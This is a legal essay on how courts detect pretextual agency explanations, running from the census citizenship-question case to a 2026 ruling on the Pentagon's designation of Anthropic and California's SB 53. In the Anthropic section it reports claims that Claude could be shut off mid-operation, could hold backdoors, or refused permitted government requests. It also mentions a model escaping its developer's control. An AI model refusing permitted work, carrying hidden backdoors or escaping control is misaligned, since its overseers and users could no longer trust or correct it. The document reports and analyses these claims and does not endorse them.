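Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, pointed out that the Supreme Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because the stated reason was a pretext. The statute lists six grounds for setting a decision aside, and none of them mentions pretext. Thomas thought that even if pretext could make a decision arbitrary, there would have to be proof that the stated reason played no part in it, since everyone agreed that an agency may also have unstated reasons.

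Thomas also relied on the presumption of regularity, the assumption that public officials have done their duties properly unless there is good evidence otherwise. He based it on respect for a separate branch of government, whose officers swear to uphold the Constitution. The presumption matters most in close cases, because a judge has to accept the honest account when an honest and a dishonest one fit the evidence equally well.

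Thomas then offered an innocent reading of the evidence. Commerce officials may have approached the immigration agencies because they thought citizenship data would also be useful for immigration and security. The acting head of the Civil Rights Division drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five other department lawyers reviewed it, including the chief of the voting section. The department had little reason to meet Bureau staff who wanted to talk it out of its request. After hearing from the Bureau, Ross had changed his plan, adding the use of existing records to the question he first favoured. Thomas wrote that a judge who already distrusted Ross could pin such facts to a corkboard and connect them with string into "an eye-catching conspiracy web".

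These readings are plausible, but they do little to show that voting rights motivated Ross. The lawyers' review suggests that the Justice Department thought the data would help, and Thomas noted that nothing showed Ross believed otherwise. But Ross could have believed this without acting on it, just as the hospital board believed that attendance had fallen. His revised plan kept the question he had wanted since his first weeks in office. Thomas would have needed some sign of voting rights in the early emails to connect them with that early wish, and there was none.

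Thomas's complaint that the Court had set no workable standard is harder to answer. Roberts conceded that no step was improper, relied on the evidence "as a whole", and did not say how large a part a stated reason must play. To show how widely such a test could reach, Thomas cited the Open Internet Order of 2015, in which the Federal Communications Commission brought broadband under stricter regulation. A dissenting commissioner said the agency had reversed itself only because President Obama told it to. A report by Republican Senate staff described meetings with outside groups that supported the change, worries among career staff and regular contact with the White House. Many important policies have similar histories. Thomas expected opponents to use them to challenge policies in court, which would burden officials with testimony and delay even when the lawsuits failed. He hoped the ruling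 would apply only to this case.

Justice Samuel Alito would not have reviewed Ross's reasons. He read the census statute as leaving basic demographic questions entirely to the Secretary, who answers to Congress and to an elected president. He warned that any of about 1,000 federal trial judges could now make cabinet officers testify whenever someone suggested that a controversial decision had an unstated motive.

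Eidelson replies that those political checks fail if the Secretary misleads the people meant to hold him accountable. Ross had given the same voting-rights reason to three congressional committees. This answers Alito's faith in Congress well, but it doesn't address his fear of intrusive questioning. Roberts took that fear seriously, saying that Furman had opened discovery too soon and that courts should rarely see a record as extensive as this one.

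### What happened to the question

The Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, which could try again with a better explanation but had almost no time to do so. The ruling came on June 27, and SCOTUSblog reported that the government had repeatedly told the justices it had to finalize the form by the end of the month. On July 11, President Trump gave up on adding the question and ordered federal agencies to share the citizenship records they already held, which was close to what the Bureau had recommended.

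The remedy was formally mild, since an agency without a printing deadline could have adopted the same policy again, openly given its actual reason, and accepted the political consequences. The administration dropped the citizenship question because the few days left before printing were not enough for a new explanation and the lawsuits it would have caused.

### A prior preference is not a pretext

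The justices returned to the subject in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). Under the "Remain in Mexico" policy, which began in January 2019, the government made some asylum seekers wait in Mexico for their immigration hearings. Joe Biden had committed to ending the policy when he took office, according to The Regulatory Review's *Court Allows Administration to End "Remain in Mexico"* (2022). His Department of Homeland Security tried to end it in June 2021. Texas and Missouri sued, and a trial judge ordered the department to continue the policy. In October 2021 the department again decided to end it and gave a longer explanation.

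The states challenging the end of the Migrant Protection Protocols cited the census case, with some reason. In both cases, a new administration had wanted a result from the start and produced its fullest reasons afterwards. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled five to four for the administration, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules That Migrant Protection Protocols Rescission Was Not Unlawful* (2022) explains. Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, called the comparison inapt, according to the California-Mexico Studies Center's *Supreme Court Rules Biden Can End Trump-Era 'Remain in Mexico' Policy*. The record contained no serious mismatch between the decision and the reasons. The administration's earlier preference did not count against it, because every administration has a policy agenda.

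The majority also treated the October memorandum as a new decision rather than a late defence of the June one, as *Brief of Professor Benjamin Eidelson as Amicus Curiae in Support of Reversal* had urged. According to Lawfare, it was for the trial court to decide whether the October memorandum's reasons were good enough.

A prior preference is weak evidence of pretext because honest decision-makers often have one too. Suppose, for illustration, that officials had wanted the result beforehand in 80 percent of honest policy changes and 90 percent of pretextual ones. Discovering a prior preference would then raise a 20 percent probability of pretext only to 22 percent. Learning why the officials wanted the result is much more informative. Someone who campaigned against a border policy because he thought it cruel, and later gives that reason for ending it, has been consistent. Ross's early emails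 showed that he wanted the citizenship question, but they did not contain the reason he later gave for it.

A preference can still lead to a pretext, since people who have already decided have a motive to invent reasons. The 2022 ruling only requires a challenger to find something more than a preference, such as staff who search for a rationale without knowing why their superior wants the policy.

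### A general test or a one-off

Legal scholars disagree about how far the census ruling extends. Murray, much like Thomas, reads it as covering only stated reasons that played no part in the decision. Thorlin would also include reasons that played an insignificant part. Eidelson, a Harvard law professor, argues for a stricter rule. He says that an agency that gives a reason for acting implies that it considered that reason sufficient, so it misleads the public if it would have acted differently without some undisclosed reason, even if the stated reason was genuine and important to the decision.

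His example is a man who promises to visit a relative in a nursing home but doesn't go, and says he was worried about passing on an infection. He was worried about that, but he cared much more about watching television and would have gone if the cable had been out. Most people would feel misled by his explanation, even though it is true.

This is close to the same-decision test from mixed-motive cases, applied to the honesty of an explanation. The smoke-alarm company's announcement passes under Murray's and Thorlin's readings but would fail under Eidelson's, because the board would have kept its pledge without the revenue motive. Eidelson's version is therefore more useful for judging incomplete explanations, but harder to apply, because someone has to work out what the decision-makers would have done without the unstated reason.

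Eidelson bases the rule on a broader reading of the census case and of a 2020 ruling on protection from deportation for people who came to the country as children. He thinks Roberts used judicial review in both cases to make an administration face the political consequences of its choices. Eidelson was a lawyer for some of the winning side in the 2020 case, so he has an interest in reading it generously. He admits that this development may turn out to be a false start. He also acknowledges a substantial objection, that the statute authorizes courts to set aside arbitrary decisions but does not obviously give them the job of protecting public debate.

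His theory might also explain why the Court took a different approach a year earlier in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which concerned a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The majority accepted the government's national security reason because there was some evidence for it, despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called this reason "window dressing". Eidelson suggests that nobody was deceived, since Trump had campaigned on a Muslim ban and voters could judge him on it. But accountability to voters does little for the people a ban excludes, because they cannot vote.

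### How courts used the ruling in 2025 and 2026

The many lawsuits Thomas had predicted were slow to arrive. In *The Limits of Deference*, McPherson (2026) examined the second Trump administration's frequent use of national security to justify its policies, such as stopping wind farms and exempting coal plants from pollution rules. By May 2026, only a few courts had ruled in cases where challengers called such a reason pretextual, but those courts had been willing to consider the argument.

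In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government's attempt to cut short temporary protection from deportation for Venezuelans and Haitians. The majority did not decide whether the stated reasons were pretexts, but Judge Mendoza wrote separately that they were. He said officials had been so openly hostile to both groups that the required strong showing of bad faith was "easily met". In February a trial judge in Washington postponed the end of the Haitians' protection. The judge thought that hostility to Black people and Haitians, not national security, had probably motivated the decision. The Supreme Court agreed in March to review that case. The Haitian ruling resembles *Arlington Heights* more than the census case, since the judge looked for a motive the Constitution forbids.

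Developers of offshore wind farms made an argument closer to the one about the census. In December 2025 the Interior Department stopped work on five projects, citing national security and referring to classified information instead of specifying the risks. Judges issued preliminary injunctions that temporarily let work on all five continue. Challengers to this order and an earlier one cited the president's attacks on wind power, including his promise that "We're not going to do the wind thing." After *Biden v. Texas*, such a remark proves little by itself, because someone who dislikes wind farms can still discover that one interferes with military radar. It is stronger evidence of pretext when officials cannot say what the danger is. According to one developer's complaint about the earlier order, the Interior Secretary offered only loose references to radar and undersea drones. Thin evidence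 was also an issue in the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a security risk. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim."

Judge Manish Shah applied Roberts's test more directly in 2026, in a case about cuts to federal grants in four states. As Law & Crime reported, the administration announced the cuts on February 1. Four days later, it used an AI model to write its explanation, which was that the grants did not match the agency's priorities. Shah wrote that an agency breaks the law when its explanation "appears contrived or incongruent" with what the record shows about how it decided. The date of the text would not have settled the matter alone, because an agency may use software to write up reasons it already has. But the record also contained no explanation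 of why officials had grouped the four states together when they began collecting data on them.

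## A 2026 application: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the census test at length when she set aside the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Lin judged the government's explanation, and nobody asked her to judge Anthropic's reasons for anything, including the policy change it announced on the day the dispute came to a head. A month later, another court considered many of the same events and reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive.

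### From contract dispute to designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could select and attack targets by itself. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

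That autumn the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

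Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3 under a 2010 law about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military computer systems. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, and noted in her order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that no domestic company had ever received the label. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

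### The evidence, sign by sign

Hegseth posted his order on a Friday. Michael dated his memo the following Monday, and Hegseth made the designation on Tuesday. Only one supporting document was older than the order, a contractor's report from February 26, and Lin found no evidence of the claimed danger in it. She inferred that officials had written the record to justify a decision Hegseth had already made. When officials write down over a weekend what they have believed for months, their earlier papers should show some trace of the belief. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had become public and Hegseth had made his threat.

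The government's description of the danger then changed. In a sworn declaration on March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk that a future update might contain something harmful. The government's lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's access to models already in use was "not DoW's true concern". By then Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not contest, that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it.

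Michael may have misunderstood the technology, which would make his first claim an error rather than a pretext. His memo had also mentioned updates, so the government was falling back on a lesser concern it had already raised. But it had dropped the memo's main claim of danger, and it went on defending the designation as if nothing had changed.

Officials also skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the secretary must tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that none were available, but Lin found nothing to suggest that anyone had considered them. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and did not discuss any less intrusive measures.

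The department's own rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganization in 2025. That may be true, but he did not say that the department had amended the rule. The change of author matters because a negotiator gains from pressuring the other side, while an intelligence official with no stake in the contract would have been more likely to ask for evidence of sabotage.

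The late memo, the missing alternatives and the substitute author could all be due to haste, so these three signs are not independent. But haste would itself need an explanation, and Lin found that the government had shown no urgency.

The Pentagon's stated reason for the designation does not explain how officials behaved towards the company. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not say it was unsafe. His threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the company was essential to national security, which Lin thought inconsistent with treating it as a saboteur. This inconsistency is weaker evidence of pretext than it first appears, because a supplier can be both essential and dangerous if the buyer depends on it but cannot trust it.

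Michael's email of March 4 is harder to explain. He wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here," two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" and one day after Hegseth finalized the designation. A contract would give little protection to someone who feared that Anthropic would secretly corrupt its software. And if a contract could remove the danger, it was a less intrusive measure than the designation, and it was nearly ready.

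Lin's opinion also contains a comparator, namely other suppliers. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Lin pointed out that many suppliers could try to slip something harmful into an update. The danger described in the final version of the government's explanation therefore applied equally to companies it had not designated, and only the government's distrust of Anthropic set the company apart.

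The measures also went well beyond the stated danger. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security. Lin pointed out in March that, under the order, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### Retaliation and arbitrary action

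Lin used this evidence to answer two legal questions. One was whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to prove that its public statements were a substantial motivating factor in the government's decision. The government then had to show that it would have made the same decision even if Anthropic had not made those statements.

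For the first step, Lin relied mainly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk rose as the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought announcing the penalty on social media, before anyone had made the required findings, was explicable only as a way to make a public example of the company.

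The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted stricter terms for two years without complaint and the private negotiations had stayed polite. She added that the government now claimed to fear tampering whatever the contract said, so accepting the government's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

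This last argument is weak, because Hegseth had threatened to make the designation only if Anthropic refused. The contradiction is good evidence that fear of tampering was not the real reason, but it does not show whether the real reason was Anthropic's public statements or its refusal to sign. Melvin Hicks had the same difficulty proving that his employer's motive was race rather than a personal grudge.

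The other question was whether the designation was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic did not have to prove the hidden motive to show that it was. Following the census ruling, Lin asked whether the explanation matched what the record showed about the decision. The late memo, the change in the stated danger and the missing steps were enough to show that it did not, regardless of whether Hegseth was angry about the press coverage or the contract.

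The two questions also differ in what evidence a judge can consider. Lin could consider sworn statements from both sides on the constitutional claim, but had less freedom to do so on the other claim. Lin admitted Michael's "very close" email, which was not in the administrative record, because the record already contained significant evidence of pretext. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without the email.

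Parts of her ruling do not depend on motive. She held that open disagreement over contract terms does not make a company a potential saboteur under the 2010 law, and that the government should first have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. According to the law firm Jones Walker, each of her three main grounds would support the result on its own.

### The government's case

Judges know little about whether a supplier will be reliable in a war, and they usually defer to the officials who have to decide. Those officials must act before anything goes wrong, so demanding proof of sabotage would be unreasonable. AI models make reliability even harder to predict. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard Anthropic's parallel case in May. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical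 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Loss of trust can also be a genuine reason, even without a technical flaw. Michael said that Anthropic had told the department in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. On this view, the department treated the company's public statements as evidence of how it might behave as a supplier and was not punishing it for criticism. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which supports the government's side, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

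Lost trust is the best explanation the government offered, and it would fully justify choosing another supplier. Lin said the department was free to do that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. But lost trust does much less to justify a permanent ban across the whole government. The incident during the operation is also a weak explanation, since Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

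The government argued that the continued negotiations showed good faith, because officials who wanted to punish speech would have stopped talking after Amodei's public statements. Lin thought the officials might well have been willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company publicly. The talks are consistent with both accounts, so they are weak evidence about whether speech was the motive. They are much stronger evidence that the officials did not sincerely fear sabotage.

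Finally, the government cited *Biden v. Texas* in defence of Hegseth's prior preference. Lin thought the facts were different. In the immigration case, the department spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied. Michael produced his rationale in one business day, after several years in which nobody had documented a supply chain concern about Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

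Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. This law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, while the 2010 law requires an "adversary". In April the court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that, after Lin's ruling, the government told the judges that the two designations were distinct actions.

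On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once because of restrictions Anthropic trains into it. The dispute over the military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had treated one of those refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix.

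Katsas also disagreed with her about motive. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had responded by giving it a contract. When Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, the department kept negotiating, and it acted only when the negotiations failed. Katsas thought Hegseth's post was mainly about the contract, and that the insults in it were a poor guide to whether the decision was lawful.

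His timeline is good evidence against the claim that the department punished Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is less convincing about the last days of February, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism, and the timing cannot show which of the two prompted the designation. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before the statement, which supports Katsas, but Michael's complaint about the company's conduct in the press supports Lin.

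The evidence about speech is therefore more evenly balanced than Lin's opinion suggests. She decided the question without a trial, on what she called undisputed facts, though Parloff noted both sides had agreed to a final decision on the written record. Katsas's account also does not support Michael's original warning. If the department acted because Anthropic would not sign, its fear that the company would shut Claude down during an operation was probably at most a secondary reason.

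Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the designation, so she did not reach the question of speech. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On November 20, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

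Lin made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Its earlier appeal, against the temporary injunction, had been on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force. Congress may settle part of the dispute for future cases. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), next year's defence bill included language in July forbidding the designation of a domestic company for declining contract terms.

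### What made the finding possible

Anthropic did not know the factual basis for the designation until after it sued. In the parallel case, Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the March 3 determination until March 19, ten days after filing. The lawsuits forced the government to produce and certify its record, which let Lin see what was missing. At a July hearing, she said the record had in some ways "gotten worse for the government", MeriTalk reported.

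Michael's declarations were useful because he made them under oath and dated them. He had told a court what the danger was, so the government could not easily dismiss his first version as a slip. A spokesman who described one danger on March 17 and another on March 24 could have said that he had been speaking loosely.

The 2010 law also required Hegseth to put his determination in writing, which fixed the explanation before the lawsuit began. When the government's lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing rules could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, Lin could answer that Michael's memo did not mention this. The lawyers also cited a leaked message in which Amodei harshly criticized the department. That message could not have been a reason for the designation, because the article about it was dated March 4, a day after the designation, and nothing suggested that officials had known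 of the message earlier.

Some of the most damaging evidence was available without a court order. Trump and Hegseth had posted their statements publicly, and Michael had sent his email to Amodei. But Katsas could read Hegseth's post as a complaint about a contract. Without the lawsuits, outsiders would have known that Hegseth was angry with Anthropic, but not that the negotiator had written the risk assessment or that the government would drop its main claim when required to defend it.

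## What the law asks of an organization that explains a reversal

Judge Lin could hold the Pentagon to its explanation because federal agencies have a legal duty to explain what they do. An agency may reverse a policy without showing that the old one was wrong, so the duty is lighter than people often expect. Private companies usually have no legal duty to explain their decisions, but two exceptions matter for AI companies. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks, and securities law penalizes some false explanations to investors.

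### Agencies that change course

The leading case, *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), was about swearing on live television. The Federal Communications Commission enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts, but for decades it did not punish a single passing expletive. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globe Awards, the commission ruled that even one expletive could be indecent and that earlier rulings that said otherwise were "no longer good law." It later found two older Fox broadcasts indecent, though it imposed no fine. An appeals court set the decision aside because the commission had not explained why its original reasons no longer held, or why the new rule would serve the law at least as well as the old one.

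Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, thought the appeals court had asked too much of the agency. The Administrative Procedure Act does not subject a change of policy to closer review than a new policy. The agency must "display awareness that it is changing position", so it cannot depart from a policy silently or ignore rules that are still in force. It must also give good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to convince a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one.

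The commission passed easily because it had openly disowned its earlier rulings and given reasons for the change. It said that an expletive offends because of its literal meaning, that a blanket exemption would encourage more swearing, and that broadcasters could now bleep out words more easily. The appeals court had objected that there was no evidence of harm to children. Scalia replied that nobody could run a controlled experiment in which some children hear indecent broadcasts and others don't. He wrote that an agency may have to produce data it can readily get, but that this is different from insisting on "obtaining the unobtainable".

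An agency owes a more detailed explanation when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its old ones, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote Scalia needed for a majority, wrote separately that an agency cannot disregard "contrary or inconvenient factual determinations that it made in the past".

If the hospital that closed its night clinic were a federal agency, it could explain the closure by saying that it now preferred to spend the money on daytime care. But if it had opened the clinic after a survey found that 40 patients a month had nowhere else to go at night, and then closed it saying that other hospitals had room, it would have to explain what was wrong with the survey or what had changed since. If the ambulance service had cut its night crews because the clinic existed, the hospital would also have to address that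 in its explanation, though it could still close the clinic.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should always have to answer the question "Why did you change?" Reasons for liking the new policy may not answer it, since they may have been just as good when the agency chose the old one. Breyer's question is more useful than Scalia's test for finding a pretext. Scalia's test also requires the agency to believe its new policy is better, but he added that "the conscious change of course adequately indicates" this. A court applying *Fox* therefore starts by assuming the agency is sincere.

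The case shows that a court can assume an agency's explanation is sincere even when there is evidence of political pressure. In a part of the opinion that only three other justices joined, Scalia wrote that "significant political pressure from Congress" had spurred the change. Members of a House subcommittee had urged the commission to reverse its staff's ruling on Bono, and at a second hearing they questioned all five commissioners about weak enforcement. About three weeks later, the commission announced its new policy, citing the well-being of children. Scalia saw the pressure as ordinary oversight. The census ruling ten years later kept the assumption of sincerity but showed that a challenger with enough evidence can overcome it.

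### What counts as reliance and as a reversal

Service advisors at car dealerships talk to customers about their cars' problems and sell them repairs. From 1978 the Labor Department accepted that dealers did not have to pay the advisors overtime, but in 2011 it decided that they did. In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new position, although courts then normally deferred to an agency's reading of its statute. The Court said the department had "offered barely any explanation" (quoted by the law firm Jones Day, 2016), although dealers had negotiated pay on the basis of the old rule. The department had not explained why the law should exempt employees who sell cars but not those who sell repairs.

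A short explanation might have been enough if the department had had no earlier rule. But over 33 years, dealers across the industry had built their pay plans around the old rule, and a court could not tell whether the department had considered those plans.

An organization can also deny that it reversed anything. The Food and Drug Administration had issued guidance on the evidence it expected from companies applying to sell e-cigarette products. When it turned down makers of flavoured liquids, they accused it of changing the requirements after they had applied. The Fifth Circuit agreed and called this a "surprise switcheroo". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the Fifth Circuit had been too eager to treat "ambiguous and caveat-filled guidance" as a firm position. Justice Alito wrote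 in his opinion that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion "is not a 'serious reliance interest'" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

Anyone who accuses a company of a reversal must first show that its conduct contradicts what it said earlier. A pledge to "aim for" independent testing "where practicable" is so loose that dropping the tests may not contradict it. By contrast, a company that reserves the right to amend a policy warns readers that the policy may change, but until it does, the company has still told them what it will do.

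In the e-cigarette case, the FDA told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from young people would be important, then did not read those plans. It argued that reading them would have made no difference. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Court clarified how to decide whether an agency's error was harmless and left the Fifth Circuit to apply the standard. The FDA's argument resembles the same-decision showing in employment cases and can be doubted for the same reason.

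### Reasons that arrive too late

Requiring an agency to give reasons would achieve little if it could replace them whenever someone refuted them. The rule against this comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganize it. The commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It said that earlier court decisions on the duties of company managers barred the exchange, though it did not accuse these managers of fraud.

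Justice Felix Frankfurter found that those decisions did not support the commission's order. The commission's lawyers then argued that its long experience with reorganizations justified the order anyway. That might have been a good reason, but the commission had not given it in the order. Frankfurter held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

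The commission reconsidered and reached the same result, but this time it based its explanation on its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The managers had delayed the outcome by four years but got no shares. In its second explanation, the commission committed itself to a position that it would have to apply to other managers or openly abandon, though critics of the rule consider the second round a formality.

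*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) combined this rule with the one in *Fox*. DACA, a programme begun in 2012, had allowed about 700,000 people who came to the United States illegally as children to stay and work for renewable two-year periods. In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended it, relying on the Attorney General's advice that it was unlawful. After a judge found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo in June 2018 that added policy reasons.

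Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, refused to consider the added reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision on new grounds, but she had chosen to defend the old one, so only Duke's grounds counted. The legal objection was mainly to the work permits and other benefits, but Duke had failed to consider withdrawing these while still sparing people deportation. She had also failed to address how people had relied on the programme by enrolling in degree courses, starting businesses, buying homes and having children.

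The government answered that a programme renewed every two years gave nobody a right to rely on it. Roberts accepted that this might weaken the reliance. Duke could have weighed it and still ended the programme, but she had to do the weighing herself rather than leave it to a lawyer afterwards.

Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule should apply only to arguments that lawyers invent in court. Nielsen headed the department, and her memo officially stated its views, so he saw no point in making her reissue it under a different title. Roberts replied that late justifications force "both litigants and courts to chase a moving target". He also thought the rule gives people confidence that an agency's reasons are more than convenient positions for a lawsuit.

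Kavanaugh is right that a memo explaining an old decision differs little from one announcing a new decision with the same result. But the second kind requires the official to take responsibility for deciding again, and to say so. The Biden administration did this in its October 2021 memo on the "Remain in Mexico" policy and won in court.

Under *Chenery*, a judge can reject a post hoc rationalization without proof of motive, simply by comparing the date of the decision with the date of the reason. Nielsen may have sincerely believed every reason in her memo, but that made no difference. The rule is therefore much easier to apply than a test for pretext, but it excludes only reasons given after the decision. Commerce Secretary Ross gave his voting-rights reason in the same memo that announced his decision, so *Chenery* alone would not have excluded it.

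### California's duty to justify a change

No equivalent of *Fox* or *Chenery* applies to companies in general. A toy maker that drops a pledge to use recycled plastic may say nothing, or give one reason in May and another in June. Courts also usually defer to directors' business decisions unless the directors had a conflict of interest or acted in bad faith.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates an exception for "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law lets each company choose its standards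 but requires it to follow them (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025).

A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days." The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define "material modification". The statute also does not define "justification" or require it to address the reasons for the old version, the people who relied on that version, or contrary findings, as *Fox* would require of an agency.

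Requiring a company to justify a change is not enough to expose pretext, because a reason can justify the change without being why the company made it. Suppose a developer replaces a three-month safety test with a three-week one in order to release a model before its rival. It could truthfully write that the shorter test catches nearly as many problems at a fraction of the cost. That would be a justification, but readers would not learn that the developer shortened the test to release first.

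A separate clause forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If the three-week test misses half the problems, the developer's justification breaks this rule. If the claim about the test is accurate and the developer hides only its motive, the text can be read either way. The Attorney General could argue that a company misleads people about its management of risk when it conceals why it weakened its tests. The company could answer that the clause covers only what it does about risk, not its reasons.

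The clause exempts a statement that the company made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". That is close to the Sixth Circuit's version of the honest-belief rule, since both require more than sincerity. A company that avoided looking at its own test results would have trouble showing that its statement was reasonable.

### Who can enforce it

Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that this leaves "no systematic way to verify compliance",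 and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these for exposing a hidden reason. The law protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their employer has violated it and report this to the Attorney General. An employee who sues over retaliation has to prove only that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This resembles the same-decision test in *Mt. Healthy*, but with a higher standard of proof. The statute applies this demanding test to a company's motives for how it treats its staff, not to its reasons for changing its framework.

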